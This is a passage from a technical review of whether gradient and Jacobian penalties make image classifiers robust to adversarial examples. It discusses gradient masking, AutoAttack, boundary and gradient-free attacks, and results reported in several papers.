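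A network can satisfy a gradient penalty by becoming more confident without becoming more robust, as in the temperature example. One remedy is to raise the temperature by dividing all the logits by a constant before attacking. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tried this on a CIFAR-10 network for which almost every derivative was zero. PGD was ineffective on the original network but found far more errors after they rescaled the logits. In their main evaluation of the same network, a cross-entropy attack at ε = 0.031 lowered accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, while a combination of attacks lowered it to 40.2%.

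Rescaling is not always enough. On the defense with logits near −200, it reduced accuracy only from 24% to 18%. That defense assigns each class a fixed point in the network's feature space and picks the class whose point is nearest to the input's features. When Tramèr and colleagues had the attack directly minimize the distance to the wrong classes' points, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

A more general remedy is a margin loss, the highest wrong logit minus the true logit. It is positive exactly when the network makes an error, and it contains no exponentials that vanish at high confidence. But it still scales with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits to get the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. For logits of 4, 1 and 0, with the true class first, the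 margin loss is −3 and the DLR loss is −0.75. Multiplying the logits by 100 changes the margin loss to −300 but leaves the DLR loss at −0.75. Over the 43 networks they tested in the max-norm, the margin loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single network, and never more than 5 points better.

### Attacks that avoid the gradient at the image

SPSA replaces the gradient with an estimate. According to the pseudocode in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), it draws a random pattern v, which has +1 or −1 for every pixel value, and compares the loss on either side of the image:

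( L(x + δv) − L(x − δv) ) / 2δ · v

It averages this over n patterns, takes a step, and projects back into the ball. Like any finite difference, the estimate can include changes in slope that the derivative at x misses.

SPSA's gradient estimate is very noisy. If the loss is linear and the image has D pixel values, an estimate from n patterns has a cosine of about 1/√(1 + D/n) with the true gradient, which is 0.28 for 256 patterns on a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker with a useful gradient should therefore easily beat SPSA. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image, because two attacks can have the same average success rate but succeed on different images.

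But when SPSA or another gradient-free attack fails, that is only weak evidence of robustness, because such attacks can also fail on a network with no defense. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, attacked an undefended ImageNet network with PGD and two gradient-free methods. PGD reduced its accuracy to zero, Square to about 18%, and an attack that estimated gradients from finite differences to about 60%. These results also count against the view in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that the choice of gradient-free method is relatively unimportant.

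Transfer attacks have a similar limitation. Carlini and colleagues recommend using a substitute model as close to the target as possible, such as the same network without its defense. But Tramèr and colleagues observe that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they generally cannot disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. The accuracy claimed for gradient penalties on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is often below 50%, and in those cases resistance to transferred images is little evidence that the claim is true.

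Boundary attacks start with an image that the network already misclassifies, usually well outside the ball, and move along the border between right and wrong answers toward the clean image. The original Boundary Attack needs only the predicted label, so neither vanishing gradients nor rescaled logits can interfere with it. Carlini and colleagues say that it often rivals the best gradient-based attacks but uses many more queries. A later boundary attack lowered the diverse ensemble's accuracy from 7% to 5% in one run and to zero after a few more. Boundary attacks are particularly well suited to testing gradient penalties because an attack that starts elsewhere can't get stuck in a small flat region around the clean image.

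### Warning signs

Before building a new attack, a researcher can look for contradictions in the results already at hand. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step attack.
- An attack without gradients succeeds more often than an attack with them.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points in the ball, finds errors where gradient-based attacks find none.
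- A larger ε does not make the attack more successful.

The checks on ε work because some accuracies are impossible. At ε = 0.5 in the max-norm, an attacker can turn every image into the same gray square, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Yet a defense that combined several networks using an error-correcting code was reported to have nearly 40% accuracy at this ε on a ten-class problem. Its designers had cited the fall in accuracy with growing ε as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues found that a numerically unstable chain of logarithms and exponentials was masking the gradients. After they removed it and strengthened the attack, accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

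If the one-step attack FGSM succeeds more often than the multi-step attack PGD, PGD is probably stuck at a local maximum of the loss. Athalye and colleagues treat this result as a sign of masked gradients. When FGSM succeeds far less often than PGD, any masking works only against one-step attacks, and a standard PGD test is enough to expose it.

Any of the five signs is good evidence that a network masks its gradients, but their absence proves little, because a network can mask its gradients without showing any of them. Athalye and colleagues acknowledged this, and Carlini and colleagues call their own, longer checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". Other researchers still began to treat the five signs as a sufficient test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to this practice, using defenses that inject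 random noise into the network as examples.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that worked without tuning for each defense. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that maximizes cross-entropy and adjusts its own step size. It begins with steps of 2ε. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best point so far.
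- **Targeted APGD-DLR** uses the same procedure with a targeted form of the DLR loss, and tries to push the image into each of nine wrong classes in turn.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. It repeatedly approximates the border between the true class and a target class by a flat surface.
- **Square** uses random search with up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

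On 49 published networks without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers reported for 48, by more than 10 points in 13 cases. For the other network, the two accuracies differed by 0.03 points.

The table below compares a PGD-trained network with four other CIFAR-10 defenses, listing each attack's results separately to show what it contributes. Two of the defenses, Pang and Chan, are named after their designers. K-winners-take-all keeps only the largest activations in each layer, and adversarial interpolation is a variant of adversarial training. The figures are percentages of test images still classified correctly, at ε = 8/255 or 0.031.

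| Defense | Clean | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD-DLR | Targeted FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 |
| K-winners-take-all | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.3 | 71.4 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 66.9 | 36.5 |

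On the PGD-trained network, the three gradient-based attacks leave accuracies within half a point of each other, and Square does worse, as expected when the gradients are useful. At least one attack fails badly against each of the other defenses. Targeted APGD-DLR is the most reliable attack, because across all 49 networks it never left accuracy more than 12 points higher than the best single attack did. The largest gap was 89 points for APGD-CE, 70 for Square and 59 for FAB. Square is still needed for k-winners-take-all, where the gradients are bad.

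Comparing cross-entropy PGD with a gradient-free attack is not enough to rule out masking, as adversarial interpolation shows. Its accuracy is 71.4% under APGD-CE and 66.9% under Square, which looks like fairly good agreement. But an attack using the targeted DLR loss finds adversarial examples for nearly half of the images that had seemed robust.

### Masked and weak networks side by side

*Measuring the False Sense of Security*, a preprint by Carlos Gomes, applies the same set of attacks to many CIFAR-10 networks, including some trained with penalties. In the table, CURE is the curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, and the Jacobian penalty penalizes the sum of the squared derivatives of the outputs. All attacks use ε = 8/255, and all figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

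| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| On FGSM images, ε = 16/255 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 1 | 63.5 | 18.5 | 13.0 | 22.0 | 10.0 |
| CURE | 77.5 | 40.5 | 35.5 | 48.0 | 33.5 |
| On PGD images, ε = 8/255 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 | 27.5 |

Gradient masking makes the network trained on FGSM images look robust to FGSM. The network is even more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, yet PGD and SPSA make it misclassify almost every image. This is catastrophic overfitting, whose cause is covered in a later section. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction and found that in such networks it rises sharply close to the image and then quickly falls. FGSM's full-size step lands beyond the peak. PGD recomputes the gradient along the way, so it still finds the errors.

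The Jacobian penalty produces a weakly robust network with little sign of gradient masking. SPSA is a less effective attack than PGD, and AutoAttack lowers accuracy by only three percentage points more than PGD does. The penalty adds some robustness, since an ordinarily trained network classifies no images correctly under attack. But the penalized network classifies only one image in ten correctly under AutoAttack and has lost a third of its clean accuracy.

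CURE shows the same signs of real robustness, with higher accuracy under attack. Gradients help the attacker, stronger attacks gain little, and the network still classifies a third of the images correctly. This is moderate robustness, and the table makes it look better against PGD training than it is, because Gomes's PGD-trained network is weak. That network has 66% clean accuracy and 27.5% under AutoAttack, while the PGD-trained network in Croce and Hein's evaluation reached 87.1% and 44.0%. Croce and Hein also tested two CURE networks on all 10,000 test images, and these reached 38.5% and 33.7% under attack, both below the 44.0% from good PGD training.

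Gomes does not state how many test images the accuracies are based on. They are all multiples of half a percentage point, and the SPSA figures are whole points, which suggests about 200 images for most tests and 100 for SPSA. With 200 images, the sampling error on a figure like 33.5% is roughly 6 or 7 points either way. That is negligible compared with the drop from 77% to zero, but as large as the gap between CURE and PGD training in the table.

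### Do successive gradients agree?

Gomes also looked for a way to detect masking with less computation than strong attacks need, and preferred two of the measures he tried. The *FGSM-PGD cosine similarity* compares the perturbation from FGSM with the one from a 10-step PGD attack on the same image. A value of 1 means they point in the same direction. If every entry of both perturbations is +ε or −ε, a cosine of 0.72 means they agree on the sign of 86% of pixel values, and a cosine of 0.07 means 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. *PGD collinearity* is the average cosine between the perturbations of successive PGD iterations, so it is low when the attack keeps changing direction.

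| Training | FGSM-PGD cosine | PGD collinearity | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| On FGSM images, ε = 16/255 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 1 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| CURE | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| On PGD images, ε = 8/255 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Both measures separate the network trained on FGSM images from those trained with a penalty or PGD, but not from an ordinary, undefended network, which scores even lower. They detect a loss that bends a great deal inside the ball, which is useful to know about a network claimed to be robust but is not the same as masking.

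The size of a network's gradients doesn't show whether its robustness is real. Masking doesn't always make gradients vanish, contrary to the common picture. The network masked from FGSM has large but misleading gradients, with a norm of 0.74 on test images, compared with 0.02 after PGD training. Adversarial interpolation has the same small norm as PGD training, but Gomes's tests also found that PGD greatly overestimated its robustness. Accuracy fell from 73.5% under PGD to 39% under AutoAttack.

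Gomes validated his two measures mainly by their correlation with the gaps between FGSM accuracy and accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack. He treats a large gap as a sign of masking, but the ordinary network has a gap of 43 points, and nobody would call it a masked defense. A drafting remark left beside this criterion reads "I am not super sure about this next part", and the doubt seems justified. The measures are best used as a quick check on linearity.

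### Passing AutoAttack without being robust

Boytsov and colleagues built networks that do very well on AutoAttack but have almost no robustness. They placed a small image-denoising network, the front end, before an already trained classifier. They trained only the front end on adversarial images, for at most one epoch and at a very low learning rate. The front end barely changes the image, so clean accuracy stays the same, but gradient-based attacks almost stop working.

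They then grouped three such networks into a random ensemble, which picks one at random for each query. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, a common image network, at ε = 8/255. The adaptive attack computes gradients as if the front end were absent. They did not run it on the networks without a front end, which PGD already breaks.

| Network | Clean | PGD | Square | Adaptive attack |
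|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 91 | 0 | 1 | |
| Single, with front end | 91 | 88 | 1 | 0 |
| Random ensemble | 92 | 2 | 76 | |
| Random ensemble, with front end | 91 | 89 | 74 | 3 |

The front end stops PGD but not Square, and randomness stops Square but not PGD, so combining them stops both. Randomness presumably works because Square keeps whichever changes seem to help, and a change can seem to help only because the network was switched. The best ensemble of this kind kept 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack's APGD and Square attacks, while the best network on RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, had 71.1%. The adaptive attack reduced the ensemble to 5%. On ImageNet the ensemble scored 63%, against 59.6% for the best ranked network, and the adaptive attack reduced it to zero. The samples were small, with 500 images for CIFAR-10 and 200 for ImageNet, so the ensembles'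 apparent lead over the ranked networks may be chance, but the drops under adaptive attack are too large to be.

RobustBench does not accept randomized networks, so these ensembles could not have appeared in its ranking. A penalized network normally has no random component, and Square would have exposed the masking in each of the single CIFAR-10 networks with a front end. More troubling for gradient penalties, the front end is an ordinary differentiable network, with none of the rounding steps or very deep chains of computation that usually cause masking. Brief training still made the gradients useless, so a smooth architecture is no evidence that a penalized network's gradients are reliable.

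AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of networks without randomness. It left 18.5% accuracy on the k-winners-take-all network in the earlier table. Tramèr and colleagues found that the loss of such a network near clean images forms a series of plateaus, and that it jumps between them when the input changes by well under 0.1% of the pixel range. A gradient describes only the plateau it was computed on, so they averaged the gradients at 20,000 random points around the current image and followed the average. This attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version of the defense to 0.16%, where its designers had claimed 50%.

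That defense was one of thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues studied, all from leading conferences. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of every one below what its paper had claimed. Nearly all of the original papers had included some adaptive attack, often one borrowed from work on a different defense. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

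A gradient penalty acts only during training and leaves no component for an attacker to bypass, so an adaptive attack has to change its loss function, starting point or gradient estimate. Averaging gradients over random points in the ball makes sense for a network that may be flat only at the data point, because some of those points will lie beyond the flat region. It would still miss a steep rise in a direction that random points almost never reach. A boundary attack is more likely to find such a rise if it starts from an image on the far side.

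## Do penalties on the gradient or Jacobian survive strong attacks?

On ReLU networks, gradient penalties give some robustness that survives strong attacks, but mainly against very small perturbations. In the most thorough test, by Finlay and Oberman, the best penalized CIFAR-10 network nearly matched adversarial training at ε = 2/255 but fell well behind it at the usual 8/255. That network was trained with a finite-difference version of the penalty, and the exact gradient penalty did much worse. Most earlier claims that gradient and Jacobian penalties improve robustness rest on attacks too weak to confirm or refute them.

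### Early tests on small images

Ross and Doshi-Velez compared their gradient penalty with adversarial training on FGSM images at ε = 0.3. They tested both against FGSM images transferred from other networks. Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better up to ε = 0.3, and the penalty generally did better at larger ε.

These transfer tests ran in both directions, so they could have detected the crudest kind of masking. Images made from the penalized networks' own gradients fooled all the other networks about equally well. Useless gradients would not have produced such images, as the results for the distilled networks show. The penalized networks' gradients therefore led to real adversarial examples, which is evidence against masking but does not establish robustness.

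Ross and Doshi-Velez also ran multi-step attacks, but gave no accuracy for them because the altered images often looked like the attacker's target class. Instead, they asked eleven people to judge the images. On MNIST, people picked the target class as most plausible for 16.4% of the images made against a penalized network and 2.0% of those made against an ordinary one. Fooling the penalized network apparently required changing the digit itself to some extent. However, the study was small and did not measure accuracy within a fixed perturbation ball.

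Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalized the Jacobian of the logits. They took a network that was already accurate and trained it further with a penalty on the Jacobian's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Their justification starts from the distance at which the true class's logit z and another class's logit zₖ become equal. To first order, this distance is

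|z − zₖ| / ‖∇z − ∇zₖ‖

and the smallest such distance over all wrong classes is at least

min |z − zₖ| / ( √2 · ‖J‖ )

where ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm. A smaller Jacobian raises this bound as long as the gaps between the logits do not shrink too. But the bound holds only if the logits are linear all the way to the decision boundary.

Jakubovitz and Giryes give another argument that does not assume linearity. By the mean value theorem, the logits change by at most the length of the perturbation times the norm of the Jacobian at some point x′ between the original input x and the perturbed one. But training penalizes the Jacobian at x, not at x′. In their MNIST experiment, the penalty cut the average norm from 0.14 to 0.03 at the clean images, and from 0.19 to 0.055 at the images their attack produced. Much of the flattening therefore reaches the adversarial examples, although the norm there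 is still nearly twice that at the clean images.

Their main attack was DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface and steps toward it. They measured the length of the perturbation it needed to change the network's prediction, as a percentage of the image's length.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.7 | 1.21 |
| Adversarial | 22.4 | 1.23 |
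| Gradient penalty | 23.4 | 1.43 |
| Jacobian penalty | 34.2 | 3.42 |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial | 36.3 | 6.03 |

The Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the distance measured by DeepFool on CIFAR-10 without lowering clean accuracy. But DeepFool and the other two attacks in their main experiments all follow gradients, so none of them could have revealed gradient masking. The comparison with adversarial training is also weak, because their adversarial training barely improved on ordinary training, whereas PGD training in Finlay and Oberman's experiments increased the average Euclidean distance about sixfold.

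### Equal to PGD training in a very small ball

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) trained many small CIFAR-10 networks with L1 or L2 gradient penalties, one-step adversarial training or seven-step PGD training, each at a range of strengths. At equal clean accuracy, all of these methods left the networks about equally vulnerable to a PGD attack. A network's average gradient norm predicted its vulnerability almost exactly, whichever training method was used. Other attacks gave essentially the same results.

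This is good evidence for gradient penalties, but only at the radius tested, which was 0.5% of the pixel range, or 1.3 brightness levels. The standard ε of 8/255 is about six times larger. If the loss is quadratic, moving to the larger radius multiplies the rise in loss due to the gradient by about 6 and the rise due to curvature by about 39. A method that controls only the gradient can therefore match PGD training at the small radius and still fail at the larger one.

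The choice of norm for the penalty mattered less than the theory suggests. On these networks, the average L1 and L2 norms of the gradient rose and fell in proportion, so penalizing either one also lowered the other. The L1 norm can be up to 55 times the L2 norm, but an attacker can exploit that gap only if a penalty changes how the gradient is spread over the pixels, and there was little sign of that.

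Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also compared gradient norms on training and test images during PGD training on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. As training went on, the norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images. A network can therefore be flat at its training points and steep at new ones. This problem is separate from any steepness elsewhere in the perturbation ball around each point.

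### A negative result and an inconclusive one

Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, penalized the sum of the absolute values of all entries in the Jacobian. They trained three MNIST networks ten times each and attacked them with FGSM at ε = 0.3. All the networks stayed above 98% accuracy on clean images. At the strongest penalty, λ = 50, their average accuracies under attack were 45%, 6% and 30%, about double those at λ = 0.1.

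FGSM is too weak to confirm that a network is robust, but it succeeded often enough here to show that these networks were not. Seck and colleagues concluded that the penalty alone "does not suffice". They had hoped that combining it with training on FGSM images would help more. The combination raised accuracy under FGSM from 95.7% to 97.6% on one network and from 95.5% to 96.6% on another, but lowered it from 98.7% to 97.8% on the third.

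Those combined results are weak evidence about the Jacobian penalty. To save time, Seck and colleagues replaced it with a penalty on the derivatives of the *sum* of the outputs. If the outputs are probabilities, their sum is always 1 and the penalty is zero. If they are logits, the network can keep the sum constant by subtracting the average logit from each of them, which doesn't change its decisions. In either case, the penalty can be zero without the network becoming less sensitive. The test also attacked FGSM-trained networks only with FGSM, so it could not have detected catastrophic overfitting.

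*Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* reports that a Jacobian penalty gives significant robustness to random and adversarial perturbations. Its MNIST experiments used a penalty weight of λ = 0.01, chosen for clean accuracy and robustness to white noise. Robustness to white noise is a poor guide to adversarial robustness, because most of the effects cancel when every pixel changes by ε in a random direction. The typical change in a linear loss is then ε times the L2 norm of the gradient. An attacker who picks the direction for each pixel can change the loss by ε times the much larger L1 norm.

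In the same experiments, weight decay, a routine penalty on the size of the weights, reduced the norm of the Jacobian from 32.9 to 4.6 without any Jacobian penalty. Many ordinary networks trained with weight decay are still easy to fool, so a smaller Jacobian alone is not evidence of robustness.

### A finite step in place of the derivative

Finlay and Oberman wanted a gradient penalty that was fast enough for ImageNet. Double backpropagation is slow on large networks, so they compared the loss at the clean image with the loss a short distance h away. The calculation takes two ordinary backward passes. The first gives the input gradient, which determines the direction d of the step. Training then treats d as fixed, and the second pass differentiates the squared difference in loss with respect to the weights w:

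(2 / h²) · ( L(x + hd) − L(x) ) · ( ∇L(x + hd) − ∇L(x) )

Here ∇ means the derivatives with respect to w. When the loss is higher at the shifted image than at the clean one, this update shrinks the difference. The method therefore closely resembles FGSM training, which also lowers the loss at an image one step up the gradient. For the L1 version of the penalty, d is the sign of the gradient divided by √3072, so a step of h = 0.1 changes each pixel value by about half a brightness level.

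Finlay and Oberman tested the penalty on a ResNeXt-34, a ReLU network, with 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images. They attacked each image with PGD, Carlini-Wagner, Boundary and LogBarrier, and kept the smallest perturbation that any attack found. Carlini-Wagner uses gradients to search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, with a loss based on the decision boundary. Boundary uses no gradients, and LogBarrier is non-local, meaning that it does not depend on the slope at the clean image. The table gives error rates in percent. "Free" training is a form of adversarial training that needs less computation because it reuses each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights. It repeats each batch m times.

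| Training | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.36 | 70.82 | 98.94 | 2.1 |
| PGD, ε = 2/255 | 6.17 | 16.80 | 53.90 | 10.8 |
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 16.33 | 22.86 | 46.02 | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 2 | 6.82 | 22.61 | 63.95 | 1.9 |
| Free, m = 8 | 19.94 | 34.09 | 61.48 | 2.0 |
| Exact penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.50 | 41.63 | 97.31 | 9.9 |
| Exact penalty, λ = 1 | 12.62 | 33.95 | 80.37 | 9.9 |
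| Finite difference, λ = 0.1 | 6.45 | 24.92 | 70.41 | 5.2 |
| Finite difference, λ = 1 | 9.02 | 18.47 | 58.69 | 5.2 |

The finite-difference version of the penalty gives much more robustness than the exact version, although both are meant to measure the same thing. The fairest comparison is at λ = 0.1, where the networks have almost the same clean error. Attacks of size 2/255 caused errors on 42% of images with the exact penalty and 25% with the finite difference. At 8/255, the exact penalty left the network almost as vulnerable as ordinary training did.

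The step length also matters a great deal. The next table shows error rates at λ = 1, and its second column gives the change in each pixel value on a scale of 256 brightness levels.

| Step length h | Pixel change | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 39.68 | 50.95 | 84.20 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 25.84 | 38.81 | 78.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 14.47 | 26.54 | 69.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 9.02 | 18.47 | 58.69 |
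| 1 | 4.6 | 5.51 | 45.93 | 83.86 |

Clean and robust accuracy both improve as the step gets longer, up to h = 0.1. If robustness came from a small derivative at the data point, the shortest step should work best, because it approximates that derivative most closely. At h = 1 the robustness largely disappears. A single long step may skip over the places where the loss is high, and dividing by h² also makes the penalty much weaker for the same change in loss. The low clean error at h = 1 suggests that the penalty had little effect.

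Oddly, the shortest step does not reproduce the result of the exact penalty, which has a clean error of only 12.62%. On a smooth network, the two should agree as h shrinks, but on a ReLU network they may differ because only the finite difference can include the jumps in slope at the kinks. Dividing by a tiny h turns these jumps into rare but very large contributions to training. Rounding error is another possible cause. A later section discusses the kinks and 2024 ImageNet results in which exact penalties do much better on smooth networks.

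The 2019 preprint by Finlay and Oberman gives a step length of h = 0.01 for the best network, while the 2021 version gives h = 0.1 for identical results. For anyone repeating the experiment, the later value is probably the right one, since the comparison of step lengths shows clearly worse results for 0.01.

### What the exact penalty failed to change

Finlay and Oberman also trained networks with squared L2 penalties and measured the networks' gradients and linearization errors. Here ω(0.5) is the estimated largest linearization error at a Euclidean distance of 0.5, and the last column gives the average Euclidean distance to the nearest adversarial example that any attack found.

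| Training | Clean error | Average gradient | Largest gradient | ω(0.5) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.36% | 3.05 | 122 | 1.80 | 0.12 |
| Exact penalty, λ = 1 | 4.35% | 2.75 | 56 | 1.31 | 0.15 |
| Finite difference, λ = 1 | 20.31% | 0.35 | 1.3 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 16.33% | 0.40 | 2.5 | 0.02 | 0.74 |

The exact penalty hardly reduced even the average gradient, unlike in the two-pixel ramp, where the gradient is small but the linearization error is large. A plausible explanation is that the network became nearly certain about its training images. The gradient of the cross-entropy then vanishes on those images, which makes the penalty small with little other change to the network. The gradient in the table is that of a different loss, based on the gap between class probabilities, and it may also be larger on images the network has not seen. That would fit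 the difference between training and test images that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed.

Using the finite difference reduced both the gradient and the linearization error to about the levels of PGD training. This supports Finlay and Oberman's view that the method controls ω in practice, although their argument for it has a gap. The method also lowers clean accuracy, and the network now misclassifies one in five clean images.

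### Are the gradients masked?

Finlay and Oberman claim that gradient regularization does not cause masking, and their attacks tested this claim. If the finite-difference network's adversarial examples had only been hard for PGD to find, the Boundary and LogBarrier attacks should have found them on most images. But the network still classified 81.5% of images correctly at 2/255 under all four attacks combined.

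PGD found the nearest adversarial example on most images, but one of the other attacks did better on what Finlay and Oberman call a significant portion. They do not report error rates for each attack, so we can't tell how much PGD alone would have missed, or whether it missed more on penalized networks than on PGD-trained ones. The original Boundary attack minimizes Euclidean distance, so it is a weaker check on the max-norm results.

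Further support comes from *randomized smoothing*, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers. It gives a guarantee in the Euclidean norm for the combined classifier, but not for the network alone. At a distance of 0.25, the guaranteed upper bound on the error rate was 90% with the ordinary network and 47% with the finite-difference network at λ = 1. A network that was flat only in a tiny region around each image would be unlikely to do so well on noisy copies. Networks trained specifically for smoothing did better, with bounds of 40% and 26% in two earlier studies.

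Severe masking therefore seems unlikely. The reported accuracies are probably still somewhat too high, because these experiments came before AutoAttack. Finlay and Oberman's best PGD-trained network kept 54% accuracy at 8/255, whereas a PGD-trained network in Croce and Hein's evaluation kept 44% under AutoAttack. The networks differ, but weaker attacks may explain part of the gap and may also have made the penalized network's 41% too high.

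### Is the penalty competitive with adversarial training?

The claim that gradient penalties are competitive with adversarial training holds at 2/255. The finite-difference network had an error of 18.47% at this radius, compared with 16.80% for the network trained with PGD at the same radius. With 1,000 images, sampling error alone could produce a difference this large.

At 8/255, the error was 58.69% with the penalty and 46.02% with PGD training matched to that radius, a gap of nearly 13 points. Finlay and Oberman claim that adversarial training has an advantage of about 5% at both radii, but at 8/255 that is true only of the network trained at 2/255, which had an error of 53.90%.

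The network trained with PGD at 2/255 had a lower error than the finite-difference network on clean images and under attack at both 2/255 and 8/255, but the finite-difference network took half as long to train. Free adversarial training with m = 2 was faster still and had a lower clean error, but its errors under attack were 4 to 5 points higher. The finite-difference penalty is therefore a reasonable compromise between training time and robustness, though it is not a substitute for PGD training when robustness is the priority.

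Measured in the Euclidean norm, the penalized network appears more robust than the PGD-trained one, with an average distance to the nearest adversarial example of 0.81 against 0.74. But this comparison favors the penalty, because the L2 penalty is matched to Euclidean attacks, while the PGD training used max-norm attacks. The penalized network's clean error was also 4 points higher.

### ImageNet

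On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman trained a ResNet-50 with a squared L2 penalty and measured top-5 error, which counts an image as wrong only if the true class is not among the network's five most probable classes. This measure is more lenient than the one used for the CIFAR-10 figures.

| Training | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.94 | 90.21 | 98.94 |
| Finite difference, λ = 0.1 | 7.66 | 70.56 | 97.53 |
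| Finite difference, λ = 1 | 10.26 | 52.79 | 95.93 |

The stronger penalty cuts the error from 90% to 53% at 2/255, but gives almost no protection at 8/255, even by this lenient measure. Finlay and Oberman did not train an ImageNet network with multi-step PGD because it would have taken too long, so these results show that the penalty is feasible on large images, but not that it is competitive with PGD training. Training with the penalty took about 34 hours on four graphics cards, compared with 20 for ordinary training. This is 67% more time, although they state 50%.

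Larger images may make robustness harder to achieve with any gradient penalty. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, in many networks with random initial weights, the L1 norm of the gradient grows with the square root of the number of pixel values. A 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image, so by this result the same ε should raise the loss 7 times as much. The theorem covers only untrained networks, but in their experiments on enlarged images, the norm still grew this way after training unless the regularization was strong.

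### Attacks exceed the estimated bound

An attack gives a minimum for the true error rate, because each error it finds is real, and a valid bound gives a maximum. For the best finite-difference network at 8/255, Finlay and Oberman's ω bound put the maximum at 55.30%, but their attacks reached an error rate of 58.69%. The ω bound is therefore an estimate and not a certificate.

This was not an isolated failure. The bound made eleven predictions below 100% for the CIFAR-10 networks, and the attacks exceeded six of them.

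| Training | ε | Bound on error (%) | Error reached (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 2/255 | 2/255 | 16.02 | 16.80 |
| Free, m = 2 | 2/255 | 20.08 | 22.61 |
| Exact penalty, λ = 0.1 | 2/255 | 25.69 | 41.63 |
| Exact penalty, λ = 1 | 2/255 | 33.05 | 33.95 |
| Finite difference, λ = 0.1 | 2/255 | 19.40 | 24.92 |
| Finite difference, λ = 1 | 8/255 | 55.30 | 58.69 |

Sampling error could explain the smallest excesses, but not the 16 points for the exact penalty at λ = 0.1. The formula is correct, so the estimate of ω must be wrong. It comes from sampled perturbations, which seldom point in the worst direction in 3,072 dimensions, whereas an attack searches for that direction.

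Ian Goodfellow had raised this problem a year earlier in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. His criticism of CLEVER applies equally to ω. The ω estimate failed here even though gradient-based attacks worked, so a sampled bound can be wrong even when gradients are not masked.

### Later work on Jacobian penalties

Research on Jacobian penalties has continued with much the same first-order reasoning. *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (2022) combines a Jacobian penalty with a gradient penalty guided by a saliency map, which marks the pixels that matter most to the network's decision, to improve robustness and make the network's gradients easier to interpret. The Jacobian term is meant to limit the network's linear response to small changes in the input, but it does not control the linearization error.

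*Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) also replaces the worst loss in the ball with a bound on its first-order approximation. The result is a Frobenius penalty for Euclidean attacks and, for max-norm attacks, the same sum of absolute values that Seck and colleagues used. The strength of the penalty should grow with ε, which is sensible, but the first-order approximation also becomes less reliable as ε grows.

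## Do penalties on curvature and local linearity survive strong attacks?

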